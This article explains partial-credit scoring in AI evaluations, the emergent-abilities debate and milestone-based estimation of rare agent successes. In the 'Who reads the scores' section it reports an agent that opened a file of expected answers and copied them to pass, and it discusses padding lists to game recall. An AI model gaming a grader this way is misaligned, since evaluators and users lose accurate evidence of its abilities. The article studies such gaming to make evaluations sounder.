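# Partial credit in AI capability evaluations and how graded scores can be gamed

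## Graded and pass-fail scores

An AI evaluation gives a system a task and applies a rule that turns the result into a number. A pass-fail score is 1 if the attempt meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A graded score can fall anywhere from 0 to 1 because it gives marks for part of the work, as a school examiner does with a proof that goes wrong on the last line. The points given to an attempt that falls short of full success are called partial credit. Evaluators use both kinds of score widely. Graded scores show differences between systems that pass-fail scores hide, but they also let a system collect points without being able to do the task. Much of the skill in designing evaluations lies in getting the extra information while limiting how many points a system can collect this way.

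### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a function *s* that takes one attempt and returns a number between 0 and 1. Pass-fail is the case in which the function has only two values. Whatever applies the rule is the grader: a program, a person or a language model. A criterion is one separately checked requirement of the task. (The vocabulary is not settled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for teams that build systems which work through a task in many steps, has "trial" for an attempt and "assertion" or "check" for a criterion.)

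Suppose a task has *n* criteria, and write cᵢ = 1 if the attempt meets criterion *i* and cᵢ = 0 if it does not. A pass-fail rule multiplies these verdicts and a proportional rule averages them:

pass-fail: s = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

proportional: s = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

The grader does the same checking for either score, so an evaluator who keeps the separate verdicts can compute both afterwards. Evaluators usually cannot recover the graded score from the final 0 or 1 alone.

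A cut-off can also turn a graded score into a pass-fail score. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, uses this method. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as a success if its graded score reached a threshold representing human performance on that task. For a set of eight-hour machine-learning problems, the threshold was the average score of human experts who had worked for seven to nine hours, so a pass meant roughly matching a specialist's day of work and could be some way short of perfect.

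Some scoring systems add an intermediate score between pass and fail. AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the reference page for the scoring functions in the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists values of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for an incorrect one. A language-model grader can award the 0.5 only if the evaluator turns on that option, which is off by default.

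### Ten planted errors

For example, an evaluator might plant 10 errors in a program and ask the system under test to list them. An attempt that lists six of them and nothing else scores 0 under pass-fail scoring, the same as an empty list, and 6/10 = 0.6 under proportional credit.

Evaluators have to plant the errors to have a known number to divide by, because nobody knows the full list of errors in real code. *PROBE* (2026) lists 2,457 bugs that maintainers of real software projects later fixed, but estimates that they would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 in total within five to ten years. If a flawless bug finder reported exactly that larger set, only 26% to 47% of its reports would match the list, and a naive grader would mark the rest as mistakes.

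*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses a closely related task, in which models must repair programs that contain up to four planted single-line bugs. The usual grader is a set of tests that the repaired program passes or fails, so a model that fixes one of several bugs gets the same score as one that fixes none.

### Three numbers that look alike

Systems that behave very differently can have the same average score. Suppose two systems each attempt the planted-errors task ten times. System A finds the same six of the ten errors in every attempt. System B finds all ten errors in six attempts and submits an empty list in the other four. Both average 0.6 under proportional credit, but the full-credit rate, which is the share of attempts that earn every point, is 0 for A and 0.6 for B.

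Two other measures also involve no partial credit. The first, pass@k, is often reported and is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. If attempts are independent and each passes with probability *p*, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With three attempts, B reaches 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94, while A stays at 0 for any number of attempts. The second measure, pass^k, is stricter. It is the chance that all *k* attempts pass, which is pᵏ. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. By the first formula, the same agent succeeds at least once in three trials about 98% of the time.

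Graded and pass-fail scores are easy to confuse because both are reported on the same scale. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports models' scores on five health benchmarks, each from 0 to 100. The HealthBench Professional score is a mean that includes partial credit. CHI-Bench gives each case three pass-fail runs, so a rate of one-third for a case means one success and two failures. On HealthBench Professional, a score of one-third might instead come from three tasks that are each a third done.

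AISI's software uses a scorer to mark each attempt and a separate function to combine the scores from repeated attempts, which seems the right approach. The function can take the mean, the maximum, pass@k or pass^k. By default, pass@k and pass^k require a score of 1.0 for success, so an attempt that scores 0.9 counts as a failure.

Evaluators can also report the best of *k* graded scores. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests how well models reason about and modify laboratory protocols, does so alongside the average over ten attempts per task. Best-of-*k* scoring depends on someone being able to tell which attempt was best. The grader can do this in a test, but a user with three lists of suspected errors and no answer key may have to check all three.

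### Kinds of graded score

The most common kind rests on a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. The score is the weighted share of the criteria that the attempt meets:

s = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had AI agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and graded them against rubrics with 8,316 criteria in total. Each rubric is a tree in which the grader marks every leaf 1 or 0, each branch takes the weighted average of the items directly below it, and the value at the root is the score. Checks on results alone would have been enough in principle, since replicating a paper means matching its results. The researchers added leaves that give partial credit for code that looks correct and for code that actually ran, so that the score would rise step by step as agents improved.

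PaperBench's weights reflect how important each part of a paper is, not necessarily how hard it is to reproduce. METR's *Bounty*, a call for test tasks that METR marked as out of date in March 2024, instead specified scores that "correspond well to the difficulty level". An agent that scores 0.5 on PaperBench has reproduced half of the paper by importance, but that half may be the easier one.

Some rubrics give partial credit for a criterion or subtract points. On some dimensions, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives 1 point for a criterion met, 0.5 for one partly met, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One response met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (1 + 1.5 + 0)/7, or 35.71 out of 100. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, gives negative weights to undesirable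 content and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights alone. A bad enough response can therefore score below zero, but the benchmark sets a model's overall average to 0 if it is negative.

A milestone is an intermediate state that an attempt must reach on the way to full success. If a task has M milestones and the attempt reaches m of them, the score is

s = m / M

Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, let language-model agents play an unpublished role-playing game with 18 milestones. One run with the model GLM-5.3-Flash failed after 13 milestones, which scores 0 on a pass-fail rule and 0.72 as a fraction of milestones reached. The same model completed the game with different supporting software. The pooled results list it with one completion in two attempts and a quest progress of 18/18, because the progress column gives the best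 attempt. A reader who mistook that column for an average would overestimate the model's performance.

For tasks whose answer is a list, the score measures the overlap between the submitted list and the correct one. Two ratios do most of the work:

precision = correct entries submitted / all entries submitted

recall = correct entries submitted / all correct entries that exist

In the planted-errors example, proportional credit is the same as recall. The attempt that listed six real errors and nothing else has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 1. If it had also listed two entries that were not errors, recall would still be 0.6, but precision would drop to 6/8 = 0.75. Evaluators who want a single number often use the harmonic mean of the two, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.75 for the original list and 0.67 for the longer one.

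Reporting both precision and recall can distinguish systems that score the same on one of them. Maniar and Banatt also planted defects in their game, one in each of 48 quest scenarios. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48, a recall of 64.6%. A language-model grader confirmed 98.5% of Astra's 67 reports and 89.3% of Argon's 56 as real defects, including some that nobody had planted. Because each scenario had only one planted defect, this recall is a success rate over many small tasks, whereas finding the same 31 defects in a single program would earn partial credit on one attempt. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports a gap between passing tests and precision, which it defines as the share of edited lines that the repair needed (with a small tolerance). GPT-5.1-Codex produced programs that passed the tests 76% of the time, but its precision was about 40% because it tended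 to rewrite correct code.

Other tasks have no list of right answers, only better and worse solutions. A delivery route can be shorter or longer. Here the score can measure closeness to a reference answer, and for a cost that the system should make small the simplest version is

s = reference cost / submitted cost

*CO-Bench* (2025) scores solutions to optimisation problems by closeness to the best-known solution, with 1 for a match and 0 for a program that crashes or breaks the constraints. *OR-License* (2026) uses a human expert's solution as the reference, so a ratio above 1 means the system beat the expert. It averages these ratios over feasible solutions only, so outright failures don't affect the average and have to be measured separately.

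Closeness alone can flatter a system that started from a decent solution and barely improved it. The remedy is to rescale performance x between the starting solution b and a strong human solution h:

s = (x − b) / (h − b)

If a program handles 100 requests a second at the start, a strong engineer gets it to 300, and the system gets it to 200, the system scores 0.5. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), in which agents tune the settings of machine-learning models, uses this formula but replaces the human result with a reference result from each task's code repository. It limits scores to between −1 and 1, and a negative score means the agent made things worse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same rescaling to compare versions of a model across benchmarks, but without limiting the scores. Its developers also replaced the upper reference with stronger models during development, so its scores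 are comparable only where the references are the same. In the example above, if a better engineer reached 500 requests a second, the system's 200 would score only 0.25.

### Who reads the scores

Developers use scores to find out whether a change helped a system, so they need a score that rises when the system gets slightly better. Anthropic advises them to build in partial credit for tasks with several components. It considers a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund meaningfully better than one that fails at once. A company choosing a model for its support desk, by contrast, may care mostly about how often the customer gets the refund, which the full-credit rate measures more directly.

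Safety evaluators want to know whether a system can do something dangerous, or how far it is from being able to. Their results feed into decisions about capability thresholds, which are levels of an ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government requires a change such as tighter security, restricted access or a delayed release. Kwa and colleagues note that many developers of the most advanced systems have committed to use capability measurements in deciding which protections a system needs. Starace and colleagues offer PaperBench as one such measurement for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the ability were finding every flaw in a program, systems A and B would have the same average score, but only B would have shown the ability.

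METR has used both kinds of score. In the *Bounty* post, it sought a set of tasks such that an agent that made very little progress on every task would be very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk. It preferred graded scoring, which can register a little progress. Its best-known published measure, the length of task that a system completes half the time, uses pass-fail outcomes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the current version as 228 tasks, each with a function that determines success or failure.

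All of these readers act on the score, so somebody usually wants it to go up. If nothing depends on the result of the planted-errors task, a list of six real errors is decent evidence that the system can find about six. Once a sale, a release or a training reward depends on recall, there is an incentive to pad the list with every suspicious line, or to describe errors so vaguely that one description fits several. The score then rises without any improvement in ability. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards a score reinforces whatever raises it. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the data company Scale AI that was supposed to write two financial risk reports. It opened the file of expected answers, copied them word for word and passed, so a pass-fail rule evidently does not prevent this kind of gaming. But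 Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), who built a graded score from short checklists in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, warn that their method would be riskier as a training reward than a single overall judgement, because an agent can learn to satisfy each checklist item separately.

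## What a pass-fail score leaves out

Evaluators accept these risks because they often learn very little from pass-fail scores on hard tasks. If every system in a comparison fails nearly every task, all the scores are about 0, which test designers call a floor effect, and the evaluator learns only that the tasks are hard.

Suppose a test has 50 tasks with 10 criteria each. System C meets each criterion half the time, and system D meets each one 70% of the time. If the criteria are independent, C completes a task with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and D with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. Under pass-fail scoring, C has a 95% chance of scoring 0 on the test, and D has a 24% chance. Proportional credit would give them scores of about 0.5 and 0.7. A pass-fail test would need roughly 3,000 tasks for C to have a 95% chance of completing at least one.

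### Spread and standard error

A score can put systems further apart without measuring them any better. Taking the square root of every score, for example, turns 0.01 and 0.04 into 0.1 and 0.2, which more than triples the gap but adds no information. A grader that assigns marks at random will also separate systems, but running the test again will give a different order.

What counts is the difference between two systems divided by its standard error. The standard error is the typical amount by which the difference would vary if the evaluator repeated the test with fresh tasks of the same kind. For two systems that each attempt T tasks,

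standard error = √((v₁ + v₂) / T)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of each system's score on a single task. By the usual convention, a ratio above about 2 means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

With ten independent criteria, the variance of a proportional score on one task is p(1 − p)/10, which is 0.025 for C and 0.021 for D. Over 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is 0.030, so the difference of 0.2 is 6.6 standard errors. Under pass-fail scoring, the difference is 0.027 and its standard error is 0.024, so the difference is only 1.1 standard errors. Pass-fail scoring would need about 33 times as many tasks to distinguish C from D equally well.

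If both systems attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other on each task and use the variance of those differences. This removes the noise from some tasks being harder for both systems.

### Ten criteria are not ten observations

The ratio of 6.6 is too favourable for most real rubrics, because it treats the 500 verdicts as independent. Verdicts on the criteria of one task tend to pass or fail together. A program that doesn't compile fails every test of its behaviour, and a system that misreads the question can fail ten criteria as a result. Exams for people have the same problem. In *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, Verhelst and Verstralen (2008) say that it is most likely with questions about the same passage, and that it can also arise when one question contains clues to the answer to another.

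The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let n be the total number of verdicts, m the number of criteria per task, v the variance of a single verdict and r the correlation between any two verdicts on the same task. The sum of one task's verdicts has variance mv + m(m − 1)rv, where the second term adds up the covariances between pairs of criteria. The average over all n verdicts then has variance v(1 + (m − 1)r)/n. Independent verdicts would give that same variance if their number were

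effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If a single task has ten criteria and the correlation between any two is 0.3, they provide as much information as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent criteria. At a correlation of 1, they provide exactly as much as one criterion, because checking the other nine adds nothing.

The table below applies this to C and D, whose average scores stay at 0.5 and 0.7 throughout. The full-credit rates come from a model in which a system's chance of meeting each criterion varies from task to task according to a beta distribution, a common way to model this kind of dependence.

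| Correlation between criteria | Effective number of criteria, out of 500 | Full-credit rates of C and D | Difference in standard errors, graded | Difference in standard errors, pass-fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.1% and 2.8% | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 179 | 3.8% and 16.6% | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 17.6% and 38.2% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 50% and 70% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Correlation between criteria makes the graded score noisier. It also tends to help the pass-fail score, because criteria that are met together produce more complete successes. At a correlation of 0.5, the graded score has only a small advantage left, and an evaluator might reasonably decide that this advantage doesn't justify the extra opportunities for gaming.

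Correlation between criteria reduces their effective number most when rubrics are long. PaperBench has 8,316 criteria but only 20 papers, or about 416 criteria per paper. If the correlation within a paper were as low as 0.1 (an assumed figure), these would be equivalent to about 196 independent criteria, ignoring the weights. Doubling the length of every rubric would raise that to only 198. The upper limit is the number of papers divided by the correlation, here 200, so adding papers would help far more than adding criteria.

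Evaluators can avoid treating correlated criteria as independent, even without knowing the correlation, by computing one score per task and using the task scores as the observations. Any dependence between criteria then shows up in the variance of those scores. For the same reason, evaluators should group tasks that share a code base or a source document.

### The partial credit model

Averaging scores works well when every system attempts the same tasks, but otherwise the average mixes up a system's ability with the difficulty of its tasks. Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for school and psychological tests, separates the two by estimating each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty.

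One of its standard models for graded items is the partial credit model, which Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, introduced. Write θ for ability and let an item have scores 0, 1, …, K. Each score j above 0 has a threshold δⱼ, and the model relates the probabilities of neighbouring scores by

log(P(j) / P(j − 1)) = θ − δⱼ

Solving for the probabilities themselves gives

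P(j) = exp((θ − δ₁) + … + (θ − δⱼ)) / D

where D is the sum of the numerators for all scores from 0 to K, and the numerator for a score of 0 is 1. Take an item with two marks and thresholds of −1 and 1. A test-taker with ability 0 gets 0, 1 or 2 marks with probabilities of about 21%, 58% and 21%. At ability 1 the probabilities are 6%, 47% and 47%.

Masters and Wright point out in *Some Fit Issues in Rating Scale Analysis* that a pass-fail item has only one step and so needs only one difficulty parameter. The model then becomes the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty.

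The graded response model, an older alternative, gives the probability of scoring *at least* j. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to language-model graders, with variants of the grading prompt in place of test items and the quality of the answer being graded in place of ability.

The partial credit model assumes that more ability always favours the higher of two neighbouring scores. Masters first explained it as a model of steps that a person completes one after another, but δ₂, the threshold between one and two marks, also depends on the third step, so it does not measure the difficulty of the second step alone. Verhelst and Verstralen show this with a problem in which pupils add two numbers, divide the result, and then either take a square root or solve a very hard integral. In their example, 45% of pupils at a given ability stop at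 one mark in both versions. In the square-root version another 15% stop at two marks and 30% get all three, while in the integral version almost 45% stop at two. The division is identical in both, but its threshold is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, in the square-root version, because the easier last step carries more pupils past two marks and leaves fewer there.

Tutz (2018), in *On the Construction of Adjacent Categories Latent Trait Models from Binary Variables*, also rejects reading the scores as consecutive steps, and shows that the thresholds don't have to increase with the score. Like Verhelst and Verstralen, he recommends a different model, the sequential model, for tasks with a real sequence. It applies the Rasch formula to each step, but only for test-takers who have passed all the earlier ones. This model seems the more natural choice for an agent that must reach one milestone before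 it can attempt the next.

Thresholds that come out of order can still be informative. *Disordered Steps?*, a note on a website about Rasch models, discusses a 47-question mathematics exam with marks from 0 to 9. Some thresholds were out of order because more people got extreme marks than intermediate ones. If attempts at an AI task show the same pattern, few end halfway, and the graded score will behave much like a pass-fail score.

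Verhelst and Verstralen prove that the partial credit model can also describe the total of several yes-or-no criteria that depend on each other, provided the totals for different tasks are independent given ability. When criteria depend on each other, a small gain in ability can lead to passing several of them at once, so the average score may rise more steeply with ability. The table above leaves out this effect and shows correlation only adding noise to the graded score. In Verhelst and Verstralen's example with two criteria, positive dependence raised the peak precision of the ability estimate but lowered precision at some other levels of ability.

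Under this model, the unweighted total of the marks contains all the information the scores give about ability. Lee and Jo (2026) note in *Microstate Response Model* that a weighted total is appropriate under a generalised version of the model, in which some items distinguish abilities more sharply than others. Those weights don't depend on an item's importance, so a rubric that weights criteria by how much they matter to a user may measure usefulness well and still estimate ability poorly.

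Lee and Jo also give a formula for the information lost when a grader merges distinct outcomes into one category. Information here means Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a result pins down ability. Twice as much of it per task is worth twice as many tasks. If a task's criteria follow the Rasch model and the grader records every incomplete attempt as a failure, their formula becomes

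information lost = P(fail) × variance of the number of criteria met among failed attempts

With ten independent and equally hard criteria, a pass-fail score keeps only 1% of the information in a graded score when a system meets each criterion half the time. It keeps 12% when the system meets each one 70% of the time, 59% at 90% and 96% at 99%. The case for graded scores therefore applies mostly to hard tasks. When a system nearly always succeeds, its few failures mostly miss a single criterion, so a graded score adds little information.

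### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic is behind a well-known argument about language models. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single wrong step spoils the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.8, the whole task succeeds 0.8²⁰ of the time, or about 1%. At 0.9 per step it succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 0.99 about 82%. A graded score that counts correct steps goes from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99, which looks like steady progress. The full-credit rate barely leaves the floor and then leaps by 70 percentage points. (Counted in errors, though, the second improvement really is the larger one. The first halves the error rate and the second cuts it by a factor of ten.)

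In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that small language models lack and large ones have. They collected many examples in which performance stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. If abilities appear this way, a developer could train a larger model and find a dangerous skill that no smaller model had shown signs of.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the choice of metric. In their model, the probability p of getting one token right (a token is a short chunk of text) rises smoothly with the size of the model. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, then

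accuracy ≈ pᴸ

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

The first expression bends sharply upwards when L is large, while the second changes in proportion to p. The accuracy formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this isn't true, but say the approximation reproduces the shape of the reported jumps.

They tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, whose four publicly available models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, performance jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an answer into the correct one, the improvement was smooth.

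They also kept exact match and generated more test questions. Even the small models then scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts. This second result is more useful to evaluators who are stuck with pass-fail scoring. The small models had looked incapable partly because the test was too short. A test with 100 questions can't measure a success rate of 0.1%, because its smallest score above 0 is 1%.

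Most other model families couldn't be tested this way, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence. In a set of examples that another researcher labelled by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice score that gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use these metrics, since a metric that most tasks use would account for most of the claimed abilities even if it didn't cause them.

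"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescores multiple-choice tasks on which the performance of Google's LaMDA models had jumped. It keeps the tasks the same but changes the metric to the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result. The jumps disappeared under the new metric. This kind of graded score requires access to the model's probabilities as well as its answers.

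In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument in reverse, using deliberately harsh metrics to produce apparent emergence in image networks too. Nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large vision models before, and vision researchers don't usually use such harsh metrics, according to an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

#### Replies

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps in scores become smooth under another metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks giving it partial credit is unhelpful and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. He has a point about arbitrariness. A grader that compares digits would give 37 and 98 the same credit because each has one wrong digit, although 37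 is off by 1 and 98 is off by 60.

A smooth metric would be very valuable if evaluators could use it to forecast when exact-match performance will take off, but Wei's other objection is that he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Even if the curve looks smooth once all the models are plotted, evaluators can't necessarily use it to predict the next model's score on the metric that matters.

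He also gives counterexamples. On a task of transcribing text into phonetic symbols, even the model's cross-entropy loss, a continuous measure of how much probability it gives to the right text, had a large kink. On another task, several metrics that award partial credit all rose sharply at the same model size. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, similarly told Quanta Magazine that discontinuities remain in the literature even for one-step predictions and continuous metrics. The formula pᴸ can't explain a jump in one-step predictions, where L is 1.

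These replies do not refute the mathematics of Schaeffer and colleagues. The choice between exact match and a smoother metric depends on who reads the score. The harder disagreement is over whether the underlying ability always grows smoothly, and there is newer evidence on that question.

#### Different outcomes from the same recipe

Studies of scaling usually train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first version 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained many models of the same size, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. On several tasks the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned the skill and models that hadn't.

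In their most controlled experiment, the researchers trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models added the longer numbers well and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have seen a sudden jump.

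Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the clusters by replacing it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The clusters remained. This wouldn't fully satisfy a sceptic, because a score based on the worst token is still harsh, and an average over tokens might have looked smoother.

The next experiment doesn't have this weakness. The researchers took two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and randomly reset their final layers 80 times for each mix of training data. They then trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the smaller model's runs split into a group near 0% accuracy and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The split also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis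 that the runs formed a single cluster (p < 0.001). The larger model's runs on the same mix all scored around 25% or better. In some other conditions, clusters appeared in the loss but not in accuracy.

The MMLU runs that scored near 0% had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the split was mostly between models that could give a valid answer and models that couldn't. The result shows that a skill can appear abruptly, but that skill was closer to answering in the right format than to knowing the material.

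In a third experiment, on English grammar, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule and a simpler wrong one. Models with three layers averaged about 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, and their scores formed one cluster. Increasing capacity to six layers made the outcomes more divided, with most models scoring 100% and some scoring 0%.

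All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers simulated separate training runs for Qwen by resetting only part of each model, because training many large models from scratch costs too much. The largest systems may not split in the same way. But the experiments show that progress can jump even on a continuous metric, which contradicts the claim that jumps are always an artefact of scoring. They also support part of the sceptics' case, since the *probability* of learning a skill often changed gradually even when individual models jumped.

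An average over training runs can therefore mislead evaluators in the same way the average over attempts did for systems A and B. A developer who trains only one large model will get a result from one of the clusters, and can't predict which one from a smooth trend in the average.

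## Estimating full success from partial progress

Safety evaluators often need to estimate the probability of something that has never happened in a test. Suppose a developer wants to know how often an agent could break into a company's network, and all 100 attempts so far have failed. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that upper bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures in a row, and a single attempt can take hours. Evaluators can use partial progress to make an estimate from fewer attempts, because an agent that never finishes a task may still complete parts of it often enough to measure.

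### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The evaluator splits the task into k ordered milestones and tests each one separately, starting the agent from a prepared state in which the earlier milestones are already complete. The product of the success rates is the estimated chance of completing the whole task:

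P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that an agent reaches the second milestone once it has reached the first. If a task has four milestones and the agent passes each one 20% of the time, its estimated chance of completing the task is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or about one success in 625 attempts.

A rate that low can still matter if failed attempts are cheap. 625 attempts at $1 each cost $625, and Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* treats attacks costing $100 or even $1,000 as affordable for the attackers it discusses.

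The advantage of the method is precision. With N attempts at the whole task, or N at each milestone, the variances of the two estimates are

whole task: p(1 − p) / N

milestones: about p² × Σ(1/pᵢ − 1) / N

where p is the chance of full success and pᵢ the chance of passing milestone i. In the example with N = 100, the standard error is 0.0040 for whole-task attempts, which is two and a half times the quantity being estimated, and all 100 attempts fail 85% of the time. The milestone estimate has a standard error of about 0.0006. The cost is roughly the same, since each milestone attempt covers only part of the task.

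*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a post by researchers who later tested the method, explains why testing milestones separately gives a more precise estimate. If a task has two milestones that the agent passes 5% of the time each, 95% of attempts at the whole task fail at the first and provide almost no information about the second. In the researchers' simulation, testing the milestones separately reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 9.5. Most of the benefit came from the first split, and eight milestones worked nearly as well as sixteen.

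### Testing the estimates

The product assumes that every success passes through all the milestones in the given order, and that the prepared states resemble those the agent would reach by itself. The milestones don't have to be independent, because each factor is conditional on the milestones before it.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked these assumptions on ten tasks that an agent could complete often enough for the researchers to measure its true success rate. The tasks involved terminal commands, short programs and puzzles, and had between two and eight milestones. The researchers chose tasks in which each part depended on the result of the previous one, which should favour the method. They ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long since superseded, 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each milestone.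 They started later milestones from states that the agent had reached in its own successful attempts, whereas Phuong and colleagues had used human-written solutions.

The whole-task attempts were graded in two ways. Under strict grading, an attempt succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value at every milestone, in order, as well as the correct final answer. The true success rate then fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted, and the true rate was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks.

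Here are five of the tasks. The last column gives the estimates from another of DeepMind's methods, which uses help from a human expert.

| Task | Milestone estimate | True rate, strict grading | True rate, outcome grading | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 39% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
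| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 25% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Repeatedly double a number | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The count of seven slightly overstates the problem, because the "true" rates come from only 100 attempts each. On two of the seven tasks, the measured rate was less than two percentage points above the interval, well within its standard error. The bigger limitation is that the method is meant to estimate rare successes, but nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 25% or more under outcome grading. For the one task where success was rare, the estimate was about one-thirtieth of the measured rate, which was itself based on only three successes.

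#### Routes that the milestones miss

The direction of the error is easier to establish than its size. An agent can succeed by passing the milestones in order or by some other route, so

P(success) = P(success through the milestones) + P(success by another route)

and the milestone method estimates only the first term. It therefore tends to make an agent look less capable than it is, which is the dangerous direction for a safety claim.

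*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* gives examples of other routes. In one of DeepMind's own tasks, the agent is told to sign up for a recipe service before installing a piece of web software, but it can install the software first. In one of the researchers' tasks, a milestone had 12 possible answers, so an agent that failed it could still continue one time in 12 by guessing. The researchers expected a calculation about a marathon runner to use kilometres per hour, but the model used marathons per hour. Sometimes the agent did the work but did not submit it.

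Order is a problem for the planted-errors task, because an agent can fix the ten errors in any sequence. The method suits a task like setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent will almost certainly download the software, create a wallet and generate an address in that order. The researchers expect fewer tasks to have a fixed order as evaluations become more complex.

#### Starting from the wrong place

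The prepared states can make the estimate too low or too high. On the task of modifying and rerunning a program, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. Attempts at the second milestone started from those seven states and rarely succeeded, which gave an estimate of 0.1%. Starting from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate to 4.3%. The true rate under strict grading was 1%.

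Starting agents from a clean state can inflate the estimate. In a made-up case, nine out of ten agents that pass milestone 1 leave a messy state behind. Agents pass milestone 2 only 5% of the time from a messy state, but 40% of the time from a clean one. The correct factor for milestone 2 is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.085. An evaluator who always starts from a clean state would use 0.4, nearly five times the correct value.

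#### Counting an expert's help

If the agent never passes some milestone, the product is zero, and Phuong and colleagues use expert help instead. The model generates several next actions, ranked by the probability it assigns to each, and an expert takes the first that seems to make progress. Taking the action at rank i multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

Højmark and colleagues point out that this factor is at most 1/2, even when the model's first choice is obviously right. A task with ten trivial steps would therefore get an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024. For their simplest task, repeatedly doubling a number, the estimate was 0.4%, about what multiplying eight factors of 1/2 would give, but the agent succeeded 96% of the time. The estimates showed little correlation with the true success rates, so they can't support a safety claim.

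### Many attempts and saved progress

How much an agent could achieve over many attempts depends on what it loses when it fails, so even an accurate success rate for one attempt isn't enough to estimate the total. An intruder who makes a mistake may lose access and have to start again, or may keep all the passwords stolen so far.

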